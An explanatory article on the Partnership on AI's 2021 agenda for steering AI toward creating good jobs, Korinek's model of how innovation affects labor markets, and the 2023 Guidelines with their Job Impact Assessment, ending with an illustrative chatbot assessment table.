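# Partnership on AI's "Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity" and the Guidelines That Followed

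## The 2021 Agenda and its case for steering AI toward workers

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, civil society groups and researchers to make AI benefit people and society. In May 2021 it published *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity: an Agenda*, a plan for steering AI toward uses that raise demand for human work. Its central proposal is that AI companies commit to verifiable targets for creating good jobs and not destroying them.

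The Agenda came out of the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative, which the Partnership on AI had started in 2020. Debate about the future of work mostly concerned how workers should adapt to new technology, but the Partnership wanted to know what the industry could do for workers. In *Welcoming The AI Shared Prosperity Initiative Steering Committee*, it asked what objective a well-meaning AI company could set itself and how the company would measure progress.

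A Steering Committee of 23 people, 24 by the time of publication, met nine times between September 2020 and April 2021 to debate this. Its economists included Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Other members included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and Intel; Damon Silvers of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions; two leaders of United for Respect, which organizes retail workers; and Reema Nanavaty of India's Self Employed Women's Association. The Ford Foundation's program on the future of workers helped pay for the work. Katya Klinova, who led the Initiative, said in the Partnership on AI's *PAI Launches New Phase of Cooperative Initiative to Share Prosperity of AI* that the committee had insisted on measurement.

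Klinova and Stephanie Bell of the Partnership, Avital Balwit of Oxford, Rafael Proença of Harvard and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI wrote most of the text, with Bell as lead editor. Korinek sat on the committee, served as the Initiative's senior academic advisor and contributed directly to the drafting. According to the acknowledgements, the document should not be taken as the view of any committee member or partner organization, so the presence of OpenAI and Microsoft staff did not commit their employers to it.

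The Partnership also worked with the magazine Boston Review on a forum that took the same ideas to a wider public. Acemoglu wrote the lead essay in *Redesigning AI*, and ten responses followed, several by other members of the committee. Some of the sharpest criticism of the case for steering AI toward workers appeared in the forum.

### Labor demand, labor share and tasks

Labor demand is how much work of a given kind employers want to buy at a given wage. When it falls, wages or employment fall, or both. Job quality tends to fall too, because workers with fewer alternatives are less able to refuse unpredictable shifts, unsafe conditions or constant monitoring. The Agenda therefore treats labor demand as the main thing to watch. It considers job quality separately, since AI could increase the total number of jobs and still make them worse.

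Economists call a technology labor-saving if it lowers total demand for labor across the whole economy, and labor-using if it raises that demand. A machine that removes jobs in one factory may still be labor-using if cheaper goods create more jobs elsewhere than it removed.

A labor-using technology can still leave workers with a smaller share of a larger total. The usual measure is the labor share, the part of the value an organization or economy produces that goes to workers. Suppose an economy earns 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40, and a new technology raises the total to 120. The invented figures below show how differently the gain can be divided.

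| Effect of the technology | Workers | Owners of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Labor-saving | 55 | 65 | 46% |
| Labor-using, biased toward capital | 64 | 56 | 53% |
| Labor-using and labor-neutral | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| Labor-using, biased toward labor | 78 | 42 | 65% |

With a labor share of 53 percent, workers earn more than before, but owners receive a larger share of income than they did. The Agenda calls for AI that is at least neutral toward labor. It also calls for calculating the effect separately for different groups, because a technology can favor labor as a whole while hurting people without college degrees.

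A technology's place in such a table depends largely on what it does to tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. Innovation also creates tasks that need people, and this reinstatement effect always raises both the labor share and labor demand. Productivity matters too, because if a machine makes output much cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, and other people get hired to make them.

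Nobody counts the tasks lost and created, so the two economists infer the balance from industry-level data, reasoning that automation lowers an industry's labor share and new tasks raise it. Using this decomposition, they attribute slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In the four decades after the Second World War, new tasks had kept pace with automation.

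The Agenda overstates this finding when it calls technological change since 1987 labor-saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo set out to explain sluggish growth in labor demand, whereas the Agenda defines a labor-saving technology as one that reduces labor demand. The study also covers automation in general, so applying its findings to AI is an extrapolation.

Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, took a more optimistic view of the history when he discussed the Agenda with Bell and Klinova at a webinar. In the transcript, GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, he cites research by David Autor and Anna Salomons, which found that earlier surges in productivity had a negative direct effect on labor, but that gains among suppliers and from higher final demand more than made up for it. Most of the AI start-ups Seamans had surveyed said they were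 selling better predictions, data management or new capabilities, and cutting labor costs was not among their top aims. His view of inequality was closer to the drafters'. In his work with Ed Felten and Manav Raj, greater exposure to AI was associated with faster employment growth in high-income occupations and slower growth in low-income ones.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity little. Self-checkout is the standard example. A store that installs the machines needs fewer cashiers, yet Equitable Growth's *Exploring the impact of automation and new technologies* (2021) describes the service as similar or worse and the savings to employers as minor, if there are any. Customers do much of the work without pay, while a remaining employee supervises them and corrects the machines' mistakes. Self-checkout hardly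 makes shoppers richer, so it leads to little new spending that could create jobs for the displaced cashiers.

### Why the direction is open to choice

Most people in the world support themselves through waged work, so a technology that lowers demand for it threatens their main source of income. "Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity" argues that society can do more than reduce the harm, because the course of technology is not fixed. It points to the pressures that produce the present course.

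The effective tax rate on labor in the United States exceeds the rate on capital, which gives a firm a reason to buy a machine even where a worker would do the job just as well. Public research money makes private investment in the same field less risky, and low interest rates make equipment cheaper to finance. Rich countries with aging populations restrict the entry of foreign workers, so firms there invest in machines to replace the missing labor. The machines then spread to countries where labor is plentiful.

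Researchers' habits also add pressure to build AI that replaces workers. AI developers compete for the best score on shared tests such as ImageNet, which measures image recognition, and they often compare the result with a human score. A system that beats people at a task is close to being a substitute for them. Bell suggested at the webinar that measuring what a person and a machine achieve together would encourage different research.

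People made all of these arrangements and can change them. The Agenda concludes that companies and governments should put more money into some kinds of AI and less into others. In *The AI road not taken*, an excerpt from his forum essay, Acemoglu gives an example from schools. Developers have mostly worked on automating parts of teaching, such as grading. They could instead build systems that help teachers adapt a lesson to each pupil during class, which would create new teaching tasks and raise the demand for teachers.

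Acemoglu argues that firms neglect such tools, even when they are valuable, because much of the benefit goes to other people. A company that makes a new task possible collects nothing from the workers whose wages rise as a result, so it ignores their gain when deciding what to build. He says researchers also herd toward whichever approach is ahead, even if another would be more productive. As evidence of the market's unimpressive record, he notes that total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not explain, rose by almost 2 percent a year in the United States between 1920 and 1970 but by little more than 0.5 percent a year over the three decades before he wrote. This slowdown is weak support for steering, since productivity can slow for many reasons. The argument about uncounted benefits is better, and Acemoglu still holds to its conclusion. In the MIT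 Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, he calls the marketing of AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition".

The drafters welcome machines that take over dangerous or exhausting work, provided that the people who did it have another income or a better job to go to. They say they are not calling for slower AI or an end to automation. "We're not anti-automation," Klinova told Seamans.

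### Redistribution and picking winners

The Agenda favors redistribution, but only alongside good jobs. It argues that the simpler policy of letting firms automate as they please, then taxing the winners to support everyone else, would be fragile. Extreme wealth brings political power, and people whose work nobody needs have lost their bargaining power, so their income would depend on the goodwill of those who had gained. Redistribution is also weak across borders because governments move money within countries far more readily than between them. A worker who loses a job to foreign software has no claim on the foreign firm's profits.

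Klinova said at the webinar that even the boldest basic income proposals came to about $10,000 to $13,000 a year. Bell thought an important subset of companies was more likely to accept slightly lower profits than any country was to enact large-scale redistribution. The Agenda contains no evidence for this political judgment.

Acemoglu went further than the Agenda and called shared prosperity based predominantly on redistribution "a fantasy". The economist Daniel Susskind criticized this claim in Boston Review. He observed that Acemoglu himself does not expect AI to make most people redundant, so shared prosperity would never have to depend entirely on redistribution. Susskind thought it more likely that 15 or 20 percent of people would be without work, and said Acemoglu had not shown that transfers would fail them. He also drew on climate policy, which Acemoglu had used as a model. Governments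 there try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming they cannot prevent, but Acemoglu's essay had no plan for what to do if efforts to redirect AI failed.

This criticism also applies to the Agenda, though less directly. Its chapter on government covers unemployment insurance, retraining and basic income, but mainly as help for people between jobs, because it assumes that steering AI will keep the total number of jobs up. Susskind does not address the problem of borders, which is the drafters' best reason for not relying on redistribution alone.

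Korinek, who hosted the webinar, asked what would happen if machines could eventually do every job for less than a person needs to live on. Klinova accepted that societies may one day have to separate income from employment, but her argument was about the time before that, when most people will still depend on wages. If good jobs vanish too quickly, she said, the discontent could stop technical progress altogether, and so "we need to pace the development of technology" to match the institutions that redistribute its gains. That remark is hard to reconcile with the Agenda's assurance that it does not ask for a slowdown.

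Another objection is that governments that steer technology are picking winners, that they lack the expertise to do it well, and that special interests may capture them. The Agenda replies that tax codes, research budgets and purchasing decisions have favored some technologies over others for decades, so a government that does nothing now sides with whoever benefited. It accepts only some practical advice from the critics, such as seeking outside expertise before choosing new areas for investment.

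The reply refutes the idea of a neutral starting point, but it does not show that governments would choose well. At the webinar, Seamans argued that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will displace workers or augment them, so a tax on technologies that displace workers would probably distort investment. He thought falling union membership and rising industry concentration deserved attention first. Bell agreed about taxes aimed at AI. She preferred to treat labor and capital more equally and to strengthen labor law. Neither measure requires officials to distinguish between products, but funding research into worker-friendly AI, which the Agenda also recommends, requires them to do so to some extent.

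### What each group could do

Half of the Agenda discusses the groups that influence AI, what each could do, and what holds each back. Nearly every section opens with questions the drafters could not yet answer.

Workers know their own jobs better than anyone, but usually learn about a new system only when it arrives. How much this matters depends on what the system does. The drafters report that workers mostly welcome software that assists them, but are warier of software that does their tasks or that hires, schedules or watches them. Unions could bargain over these systems, but union membership in the United States had fallen to about 12 percent, and unions negotiate with employers, while the software often comes from another company in another country. German law gives workers more influence, through works councils and between a third and a half of the seats on company boards. One response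 in Boston Review treats this imbalance of power as the central problem. It argues that without strong labor protections, corporations use new technology to extract as much as they can from workers, and it cites Walmart's early use of scheduling algorithms as an example.

Companies that develop AI decide which tasks to work on, whom to sell to and how much control to keep after the sale. "Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity" argues that a feedback loop misleads these companies. Research aims to match human performance, so the obvious products automate jobs. Business customers can buy only what is on offer, and developers then treat the purchases as proof that customers want automation. Asking frontline workers what would help them could break the loop. But tools that complement people are harder to build than tools that automate a single task, and investors value firms that look like technology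 companies more highly than firms that depend on many employees.

Businesses that buy AI have little say over which products exist, but they have a great deal of control over how they use them. One firm can use training software to coach workers, while another uses the same software to justify punishing them. The Agenda also appeals to these businesses' self-interest, citing a McKinsey survey in which companies more often gained from using AI to increase revenue than from using it to cut costs.

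The Agenda expects the most from the largest investors. A venture fund needs a few start-ups to succeed, but a pension fund owns shares in both technology companies and companies that sell to ordinary households, so it loses money if automation leaves those households with less to spend. Skilled AI researchers also have leverage, because they are scarce and can choose employers whose products they approve of.

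Governments have the widest range of tools. The United States spent roughly $1 billion on non-defense AI research in 2019 and $4 billion on defense AI. It could screen research proposals for their likely effect on jobs, buy different technology, change its taxes and protect workers from abusive monitoring. The Agenda also calls for better retraining and praises Sweden's job security councils, which employers fund to help laid-off workers. Nine in ten of the job seekers who came to the councils found work within seven months. Klinova cautioned that retraining is "a losing battle" if the number of good jobs keeps falling.

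Poorer countries cannot use most of these tools. Klinova showed the webinar a photograph of self-order kiosks in a South African fast-food restaurant. Once a company had paid to develop the kiosks for the American market, installing them elsewhere cost so little that even low-wage workers could not compete, and South Africa's unemployment rate was already 29 percent. This mechanism is plausible, but Klinova admitted that she used a photograph because nobody had data on how large such spillovers are.

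The Agenda does explain why the usual measures fail in countries that rely on foreign AI. A government with a small research budget can do little to redirect AI, and its tax code has little influence on foreign developers. Each extra installation is so cheap that local incentives also have little effect on the firms that install the machines. Unions have no power over a foreign company whose automation puts a local employer out of business, and many workers have informal jobs with no union. Governments often cannot afford retraining or income support on the scale required. The Agenda offers these governments only two suggestions: being selective about which foreign systems they let in, and enforcing better conditions for people who label data for AI companies abroad.

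## Job targets and how to measure them, 2021–2022

By 2021 many organizations had published principles declaring that everyone should share in the wealth from AI. The Partnership on AI's Agenda identified none that had turned such a principle into a target outsiders could check. It used carbon targets as its model. When a company pledges to cut its emissions by a stated amount, the public can hold it to that amount, and the Agenda credited such pledges with helping to steer the energy industry away from fossil fuels. The earliest use of the analogy it identified was in a talk Acemoglu gave in October 2019.

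The drafters set four requirements for what they called a "shared prosperity target". The definition of success has to be public. Anyone examining the company must be able to tell unambiguously whether it is making meaningful progress. The target should rest on the best available theory and evidence and change as the evidence changes. It should also be consistent with the standards companies already have to meet.

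The target would cover the number of jobs, their pay and their quality, which is the hardest of the three to measure. The International Labour Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have respected indicators of job quality, but these describe whole countries, and someone would have to adapt them for a single company. Many also depend on surveys, so a software developer would need its customers' help to learn how their workers were faring.

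The simplest measures of employment and pay are a company's own headcount and payroll. The drafters also wanted its labor share for each category of worker, because high executive pay can hide a fall in everyone else's share. They asked for similar breakdowns by race, gender, age, education and income. Without these breakdowns, a company could meet its target by replacing a thousand clerks with a thousand engineers in another city.

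A company can also improve its figures by outsourcing its worst-paid work. AI companies often use contractors to label training data. These workers aren't on the AI company's payroll, and some may earn less than a living wage. The Agenda therefore aims to track suppliers' labor share too. Customers were a harder problem, since a firm that sells automation software may cause most of its job losses at the companies that buy it. The seller could restrict uses in its licenses, refuse to sell to some buyers or design the product to prevent certain uses. The Agenda leaves open how far this responsibility extends. Companies that report emissions face the same question over "Scope 3" emissions, which come from their suppliers and customers.

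Carbon targets have proved a weaker model than the drafters hoped. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Nine percent missed their targets, and another 31 percent had targets that "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no information about the outcome, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and the market hardly reacted. About 60 percent of the firms met their targets, so pledges may have some value, but firms that missed them faced few consequences. The NewClimate Institute also warns that Scope 3 figures may not be comparable from one year to the next, because companies' business models and market shares change.

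Carbon accounting at least has a common unit, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Jobs lack one, because a job gained in Seattle does not offset a job lost in Manila. The drafters recognized that companies' own reports might not be enough, so they suggested certifiers like those for fair-trade goods, or mandatory reporting modeled on financial reporting.

### Why augmentation can still cut jobs

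Many AI companies said that their products augmented workers and did not replace them. The drafters distrusted this claim because no measurements supported it. A company could sell software that eliminated jobs, or that raised output by monitoring workers and pushing them harder, and still call it augmentation. Even if a tool made workers more productive, their employer did not have to pay them more.

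Jobs can also disappear when AI does make workers more productive. In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) describe a firm whose AI lets each worker produce 10 percent more per hour. The firm can now make the same amount with about 10 percent fewer workers, and if it cannot sell more, it may lay off the rest. If it cuts its price and customers buy a lot more, it may keep everyone or even hire. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

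Klinova and Korinek give no formula, but a simple one illustrates their point. Suppose the elasticity of demand is a constant, *e*, wages are the firm's only cost, and the firm passes all its savings on to customers. If each worker makes 1.1 times as much as before, the price is divided by 1.1 and sales are multiplied by 1.1^*e*. The firm then needs 1.1^(*e* − 1) times as many workers. At an elasticity of 0 it needs about 9 percent fewer, which Klinova and Korinek round to 10. At 0.5 it needs 4.7 percent fewer, at 1 the same number, and at 2 it needs 10 percent more.

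In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives a more extreme example. Ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. Real productivity gains are smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them at 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. With a 30 percent gain and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a loss of 12 percent of jobs.

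An elasticity above 1 protects workers only as long as extra sales require extra people. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which firms can fill a position with a person or an AI. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4, because firms grew enough to take on AI without dismissing many people. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that an elasticity above 1 is not enough to protect workers when AI can do a whole job.

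Acemoglu is also cautious about augmentation. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that tools that make people faster at what they already do, such as an electric cable stripper for an electrician, have an ambiguous effect on pay, because higher output can push down the price of the work. They consider technology unambiguously good for workers only when it creates new tasks that require new expertise.

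Still, the difference between augmenting and automating seems to matter in practice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Most of the change came in occupations where AI automates work. Firms' own descriptions may not reveal which kind of AI they have, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 percent of firms used AI to augment tasks and only 2 percent reported reducing employment. Yet in the same data, firms that deployed AI across business functions tended to have falling employment. This is only a correlation, but it supports the drafters' view that someone should measure the effect.

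### Seven questions about a chatbot

Klinova and Korinek turned their reasoning into seven questions that a developer who knows no economics could answer. They applied the questions to a customer service chatbot.

1. Which workers will the system displace, and where? Customer service agents around the world, especially in the United States, India and the Philippines. Most have formal jobs with predictable hours and earnings.
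2. For which workers will it create demand? Engineers, salespeople and product managers, most of them with degrees and living in a few places. There will probably be fewer of these jobs, because one chatbot company can serve many clients.
3. Will the company sell more and need more workers as a result? Possibly, if cheaper support lets it cut prices. It may then hire a few more people of all kinds, though not many customer service agents.
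4. What will happen to its suppliers? They will sell it less office space and fewer workstations, but higher sales could increase its other purchases.
5. What will happen to competitors? If the company cuts its prices, they may lose customers and lay people off.
6. What will happen to firms whose products go together with the company's own? Klinova and Korinek expected no significant effect.
7. How will wages adjust? Former agents will compete for other jobs and push down unskilled wages, while engineers' wages will rise and owners of capital will earn more.

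They concluded that the chatbot would probably increase inequality. They rated driverless grocery delivery, their other example, slightly better because many displaced drivers could find work picking orders in the stores.

The questions make developers think about people outside the firm, but the answers give only the direction and rough size of each effect. A company that buys a chatbot may rent less office space and also sell more of its product, and the method doesn't show which effect matters more for jobs. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first two answers. Klinova and Korinek acknowledged that the indirect effects were very uncertain and that they had left out job quality. They argued that developers should still consider the likely consequences despite the uncertainty.

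### Korinek's fast-food calculation

A year later, Korinek (2022) quantified these steps in *How innovation affects labor markets*. The paper, a Brookings Institution working paper that the Initiative helped fund, divides the effect of an innovation into five channels. The direct channel is the change in the labor and materials a firm needs for its existing output. The demand channel is the extra labor it needs if lower prices or better products increase its sales. The vertical channel covers its suppliers, and the horizontal channel covers its competitors and the makers of complementary products. The last channel is reallocation, in which people who are no longer needed find work elsewhere and wages adjust until the labor market has absorbed them.

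Korinek's example is a fictional fast-food chain with $8 billion in revenue. It employs 200,000 unskilled workers at $20,000 a year each and 2,000 graduates at its headquarters at $100,000 each. It automates part of burger flipping, so it needs 10 percent less labor in its restaurants, but it hires 500 more graduates to develop and maintain the machines. It also cuts its prices by 4 percent.

| Channel | What happens | Unskilled jobs |
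|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restaurants need 10% less labor | −20,000 |
| Demand | Units sold rise by 11.1% | +20,000 |
| Vertical | Food suppliers expand | +2,600 |
| Horizontal | Competitors lose customers | −16,519 |
| Net effect before reallocation | | −13,919 |
| Reallocation | Workers find jobs elsewhere, at lower wages | +13,919 |

Korinek calculates the supplier figure from the chain's spending on food, which is $1 billion a year. He assumes that 46 percent of this pays for farm labor, enough to employ 23,000 workers, so buying 11.1 percent more food requires about 2,600 more. He also assumes that two-thirds of the chain's new business comes from competitors, who lose $593 million in revenue as a result. He converts this loss into jobs using the chain's original ratio of workers to revenue. That ratio includes farm workers, so some of the 16,519 lost jobs are on farms that supply the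 competitors.

The chain has as many unskilled workers as before, so it could truthfully announce that it had automated its kitchens without a net loss of unskilled jobs. A target based on its own headcount would show no harm, but the share of value added that goes to each category of worker would show some. Korinek's table gives revenue of $8,533 million after the price cut. (His text has $8.89 billion, which values the extra sales at the old price.) If value added is revenue minus the cost of food, the unskilled workers' share falls from 57 to 54 percent, while the chain's net income rises from $800 million to $1,172 million. This measure still leaves out the people who lost their jobs at competitors.

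Korinek estimates the effect on wages with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which each group's share of total income stays constant. He sets the share at 26 percent for unskilled workers and 34 percent for skilled ones. Unskilled workers lose $223 million a year in wages. Of that, $206 million is lost because the rest of the economy absorbs about 13,900 unskilled workers, and $17 million because the chain has hired 500 graduates away from other employers, whose unskilled staff become less productive without them. Skilled workers gain $105 million because graduates are scarcer and each has more unskilled people to work with.

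Korinek appears to have swapped the two groups' shares in the terms for how each group affects the other's pay. With the shares corrected, unskilled workers lose about $219 million and skilled workers gain about $128 million. These figures still support his broader conclusion that the machine moves more than $200 million away from unskilled workers and more than $100 million toward skilled ones.

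The loss is spread thinly over unskilled workers throughout the economy. The 13,919 workers who have to change jobs also lose pay while they search. Korinek gives a formula for this cost but leaves it out of the example. If their search took six months on average, they would lose about $139 million in total.

Meanwhile, the workers' move to new jobs adds $228 million to output elsewhere. Klinova and Korinek had compared lost jobs to pollution because in both cases a company harms others without compensating them. The comparison is imperfect because unpriced pollution makes an economy less efficient, while markets in Korinek's basic model are already efficient and unskilled workers can still lose. In that model, the case for choosing a different technology depends on who should get the money, which a company cannot decide by measurement alone.

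### What a company could know in advance

Korinek designed the method around data that corporate finance departments already collect. The fast-food chain would know its payroll and its food bill, and after a trial in a few restaurants it could estimate fairly well how much labor the machine saves. It also sets its own prices. If it kept them unchanged, it would need 20,000 fewer workers and earn $1,150 million. With the price cut, it keeps all of those workers and earns $22 million more. But most of the benefit to workers comes from taking sales from competitors, so across the economy the price cut saves only about 6,000 jobs.

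The chain has to estimate how customers will respond. Korinek's figures imply an elasticity of about 2.8. If it were 1, sales would rise by roughly 4 percent and the chain would need 12,800 fewer unskilled workers. Most of the 2.8, which sounds high for burgers, comes from customers who switch chains. His assumptions imply an elasticity of only about 0.9 for fast food as a whole, so the industry loses jobs even though the chain does not. *The Demand for Disaggregated Food-Away-from-Home and Food-at-Home Products* (Okrent and Alston, 2012), written for the Department of Agriculture, found that demand for limited-service meals, which include fast food, responded much less to price than demand for full-service restaurants. A chain could refine its own estimate from past price changes, although a price cut that competitors ignored last time might start a price war now.

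The effect on competitors is harder to predict, and the result depends heavily on it. Korinek assumed that competitors would keep their prices the same. When he raised the share of new business taken from them to five-sixths, their losses grew to 20,600 jobs. If the share were about a tenth, the net loss would disappear. He also found that if every competitor could copy the machine freely, the net loss would be 35,600 jobs, compared with about 13,900 in the original case. The chain's managers cannot know in advance whether competitors will copy the machine.

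There is still good reason to include competitors. Korinek cites studies of industrial robots in which employment grew at the firms that adopted them and fell at their competitors. MIT Sloan describes a similar pattern with AI. Although AI could not do food service work, food service jobs declined relative to others because employers that did not use AI grew more slowly.

It is even harder for a company to observe whether people who lose their jobs find new ones. Korinek derives his wage figures from a formula for the whole economy and assumes that everyone eventually finds another job. Better public statistics would help with some of this, and The Argument reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time.

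All this makes it hard to set verifiable targets, as the Agenda requires. An auditor could check the chain's payroll, prices and food purchases, but the jobs lost at competitors are an estimate. An auditor who visited those competitors would see smaller workforces but couldn't tell how much the chain's machine had contributed. Korinek advised companies that wanted to avoid hurting workers to weigh possible losses more heavily than possible gains in their forecasts. A company that followed this advice would sometimes give up a product that would have done no harm.

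## The 2023 Guidelines and their job impact assessment

The economic models of 2021 and 2022 dealt with the number of jobs and their pay. The Partnership on AI asked people who already worked with AI about job quality. It drew on their answers, the models and Klinova's study of AI policy for its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), a voluntary tool for judging how an AI system is likely to affect workers.

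### What workers liked and disliked

For *AI and Job Quality*, Bell (2022) collected diaries from 78 workers between November 2021 and March 2022 and interviewed 47 of them. Twenty of the 78 were customer service agents in India, 41 labeled images and videos for AI training in a country in sub-Saharan Africa, and 17 worked in American warehouses.

Most of the workers had something good to say about AI. The Indian agents liked software that filled in the details of each call, because it saved time and spared their eyes and wrists. Some warehouse workers welcomed robots that brought items to them, since the job could otherwise mean walking 10 or 20 miles a day, though others missed the exercise. The workers' complaints were mostly about pressure. One American described software that timed every task and bathroom trip. Her employer commonly fired people who fell behind, so she and some of her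 colleagues skipped safe lifting techniques to save time.

The effect on workers depended largely on how their employer used AI. In the Indian call centers, software monitored calls for keywords and tone of voice and suggested what the agent should do next. Some companies let agents ignore the suggestions. Others expected agents to follow almost all of them, including ones the agents thought wrong, or used the software's scores in performance reviews. Agents who could overrule the software felt more in control of the service they gave.

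A finding about core tasks, the ones that define a job, did the most to shape the Guidelines. According to the Partnership on AI, frontline workers appreciated AI that helped them with core tasks or took over peripheral ones, but automating core tasks was associated with lower job satisfaction. Bell's evidence for this association is mixed. The African workers' core task was drawing careful outlines around objects, and new software did much of it for them. Some who had thought of this work as a craft now described themselves as "fixing" or "cleaning" the software's output. Yet a strong majority preferred the new tool because it was faster and less tedious.

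That preference may not be typical. The workers' employer had developed the software and introduced them to Bell, although it never saw their individual answers. It had also assigned them to test the tool, without the strict targets their colleagues faced. The Guidelines rely on a separate paper by Valentine and Hinds for the link between automated core tasks and dissatisfaction.

Workers also had ideas that nobody had asked them for. Several Indian agents wanted a warning before taking a call from an angry customer. One of the African workers thought of setting aside the images the software got wrong and correcting them in one batch, but considered making such suggestions outside the job. Bell concluded that workers should have a say in development from the start. Her study covered 78 people in three places, so it could show what kinds of benefit and harm occur, but not how common they are.

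### Why so much AI replaces labor

In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, a draft chapter for a handbook on AI governance, Klinova (2021) looked for the causes of AI's focus on saving labor. She used the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's scheme, in which four forces regulate any activity: law, markets, social norms and "architecture" (the built-in features of the setting).

The Agenda had already discussed many of the legal and market factors, including taxes that favor machines and immigration rules that make labor scarce. Klinova added the example of trucking, where an industry group had forecast a shortage of 160,000 American drivers by 2028. The United States could admit that many immigrants, or it could develop driverless trucks and displace all 3.6 million of its truck drivers.

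Norms are harder to measure. Klinova read the self-descriptions of the organizations with the most authors at a leading machine learning conference. Among the private laboratories, only Microsoft Research said it aimed to complement people. She also cited research showing that technology elites tend to favor redistribution but oppose regulation of technology. In her view, this combination encourages them to automate and rely on the tax system to make up for lost wages.

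She conceded that a new technology's effect on labor demand is very hard to predict. Basic research has many later uses, and a self-driving vehicle that displaces drivers on ordinary roads may also take people to places too dangerous for a human driver. Comparing a technology's effect with the present can also mislead, because its developers might otherwise have built something else. In a summary also titled *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, Klinova (2023) called this objection "well-founded" but said it was no reason to ignore the incentives that push companies toward automation.

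Any company can say that its AI augments workers, so buyers and regulators learn nothing from the claim alone. In 2021, Klinova proposed that companies support it with published figures on labor demand and job quality, and with independent surveys of the workers.

### How the assessment works

The Partnership on AI noted on the Guidelines' home page that medicine tests its innovations rigorously, but the AI field had no established way to assess its effects on inequality or job quality. Klinova, Bell and their colleague Sonam Jindal designed the Job Impact Assessment to fill this gap. Companies, governments and unions can use it on any AI system.

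The assessor must first consider all 10 signals of opportunity and 18 signals of risk. The opportunities include making workers more productive, creating new paid tasks, suiting poorer countries and raising the share of revenue that goes to workers. Two others are whether workers asked for the system and whether they helped to develop it. Some risks concern the supply of jobs, such as moving jobs away from places that have few. More than half concern how employers treat people at work, for example by shortening their breaks, watching them more closely or using software to predict the lowest wage each person will accept.

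The assessor next records who stands to gain or lose, by skill, place and demographic group, and how this might change over time. The assessor then repeats the exercise for upstream and downstream markets to identify effects on suppliers, clients and competitors.

Finally, the organization chooses a mitigation for every risk, beginning with the most severe. Severity, as the United Nations' principles on business and human rights define it, depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. A mitigation can remove the risk, reduce it or compensate the people affected. If no mitigation works, the Guidelines say there is a strong argument for changing the system or its use. Affected workers should take part in the assessment, and when groups' interests conflict, those of the more vulnerable group should get more weight.

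Assessors should mark a signal as present if its likelihood is above zero or if they are unsure. A system also warrants attention if it eliminates more than 10 percent of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output. Suppose that solving problems accounts for 80 percent of the importance of an agent's work and typing up calls for 20 percent. Software that did half the typing would eliminate 10 percent and so would not exceed the threshold, however many hours it saved. Korinek's fast-food machine, which cuts restaurant labor by 10 percent, would also be exactly at the threshold. The Guidelines don't explain why the threshold is 10 percent.

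Under the Guidelines, opportunities do not offset risks, so a company can't excuse a danger to one group by pointing to a benefit for another. The Guidelines consider a system's risks unjustified if it has no opportunity signal. But they call the analysis "not prescriptive", and a risk signal does not automatically mean a company should abandon a product.

Some opportunities carry extra conditions. Higher productivity doesn't count if it comes mainly from making people work harder, or if the gain is very small or never reaches customers. Better job quality doesn't count if the system only repairs damage from earlier AI, as when a company uses AI to set targets that encourage dangerous overwork and then buys AI-based safety software to deal with the injuries.

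### A customer service chatbot

The Guidelines use call centers as an example several times but do not include a full assessment of a chatbot. The table below applies some of their signals to an invented chatbot. A company uses it to answer routine questions and passes difficult customers to human agents. The company trained the chatbot on recordings of those agents without asking or paying them.

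| Type | Signal | Reading for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Widely distributed benefits | Present: customers get answers at any hour, and perhaps lower prices |
| Opportunity | Higher worker productivity | Absent if the company keeps the savings |
| Opportunity | New paid tasks | Present, but few: people maintain the chatbot and correct its mistakes |
| Opportunity | Suitable for poorer countries | Absent: it saves labor where labor is plentiful |
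| Opportunity | Need expressed by workers | Absent: managers had the idea |
| Risk | Core tasks eliminated | Present: routine questions are far more than 10% of the job |
| Risk | Work shifted to unpaid or worse-paid people | Present: customers do more of the work of solving their own problems |
| Risk | Jobs leave places with few others | Present if the call centers are in such places |
| Risk | Training data taken without consent or pay | Present: agents' recordings helped to build their replacement |
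| Risk | Harder tasks | Present: agents are left with the angry and complicated calls |
| Risk | Fewer chances to learn on the job | Present: beginners lose the easy calls |

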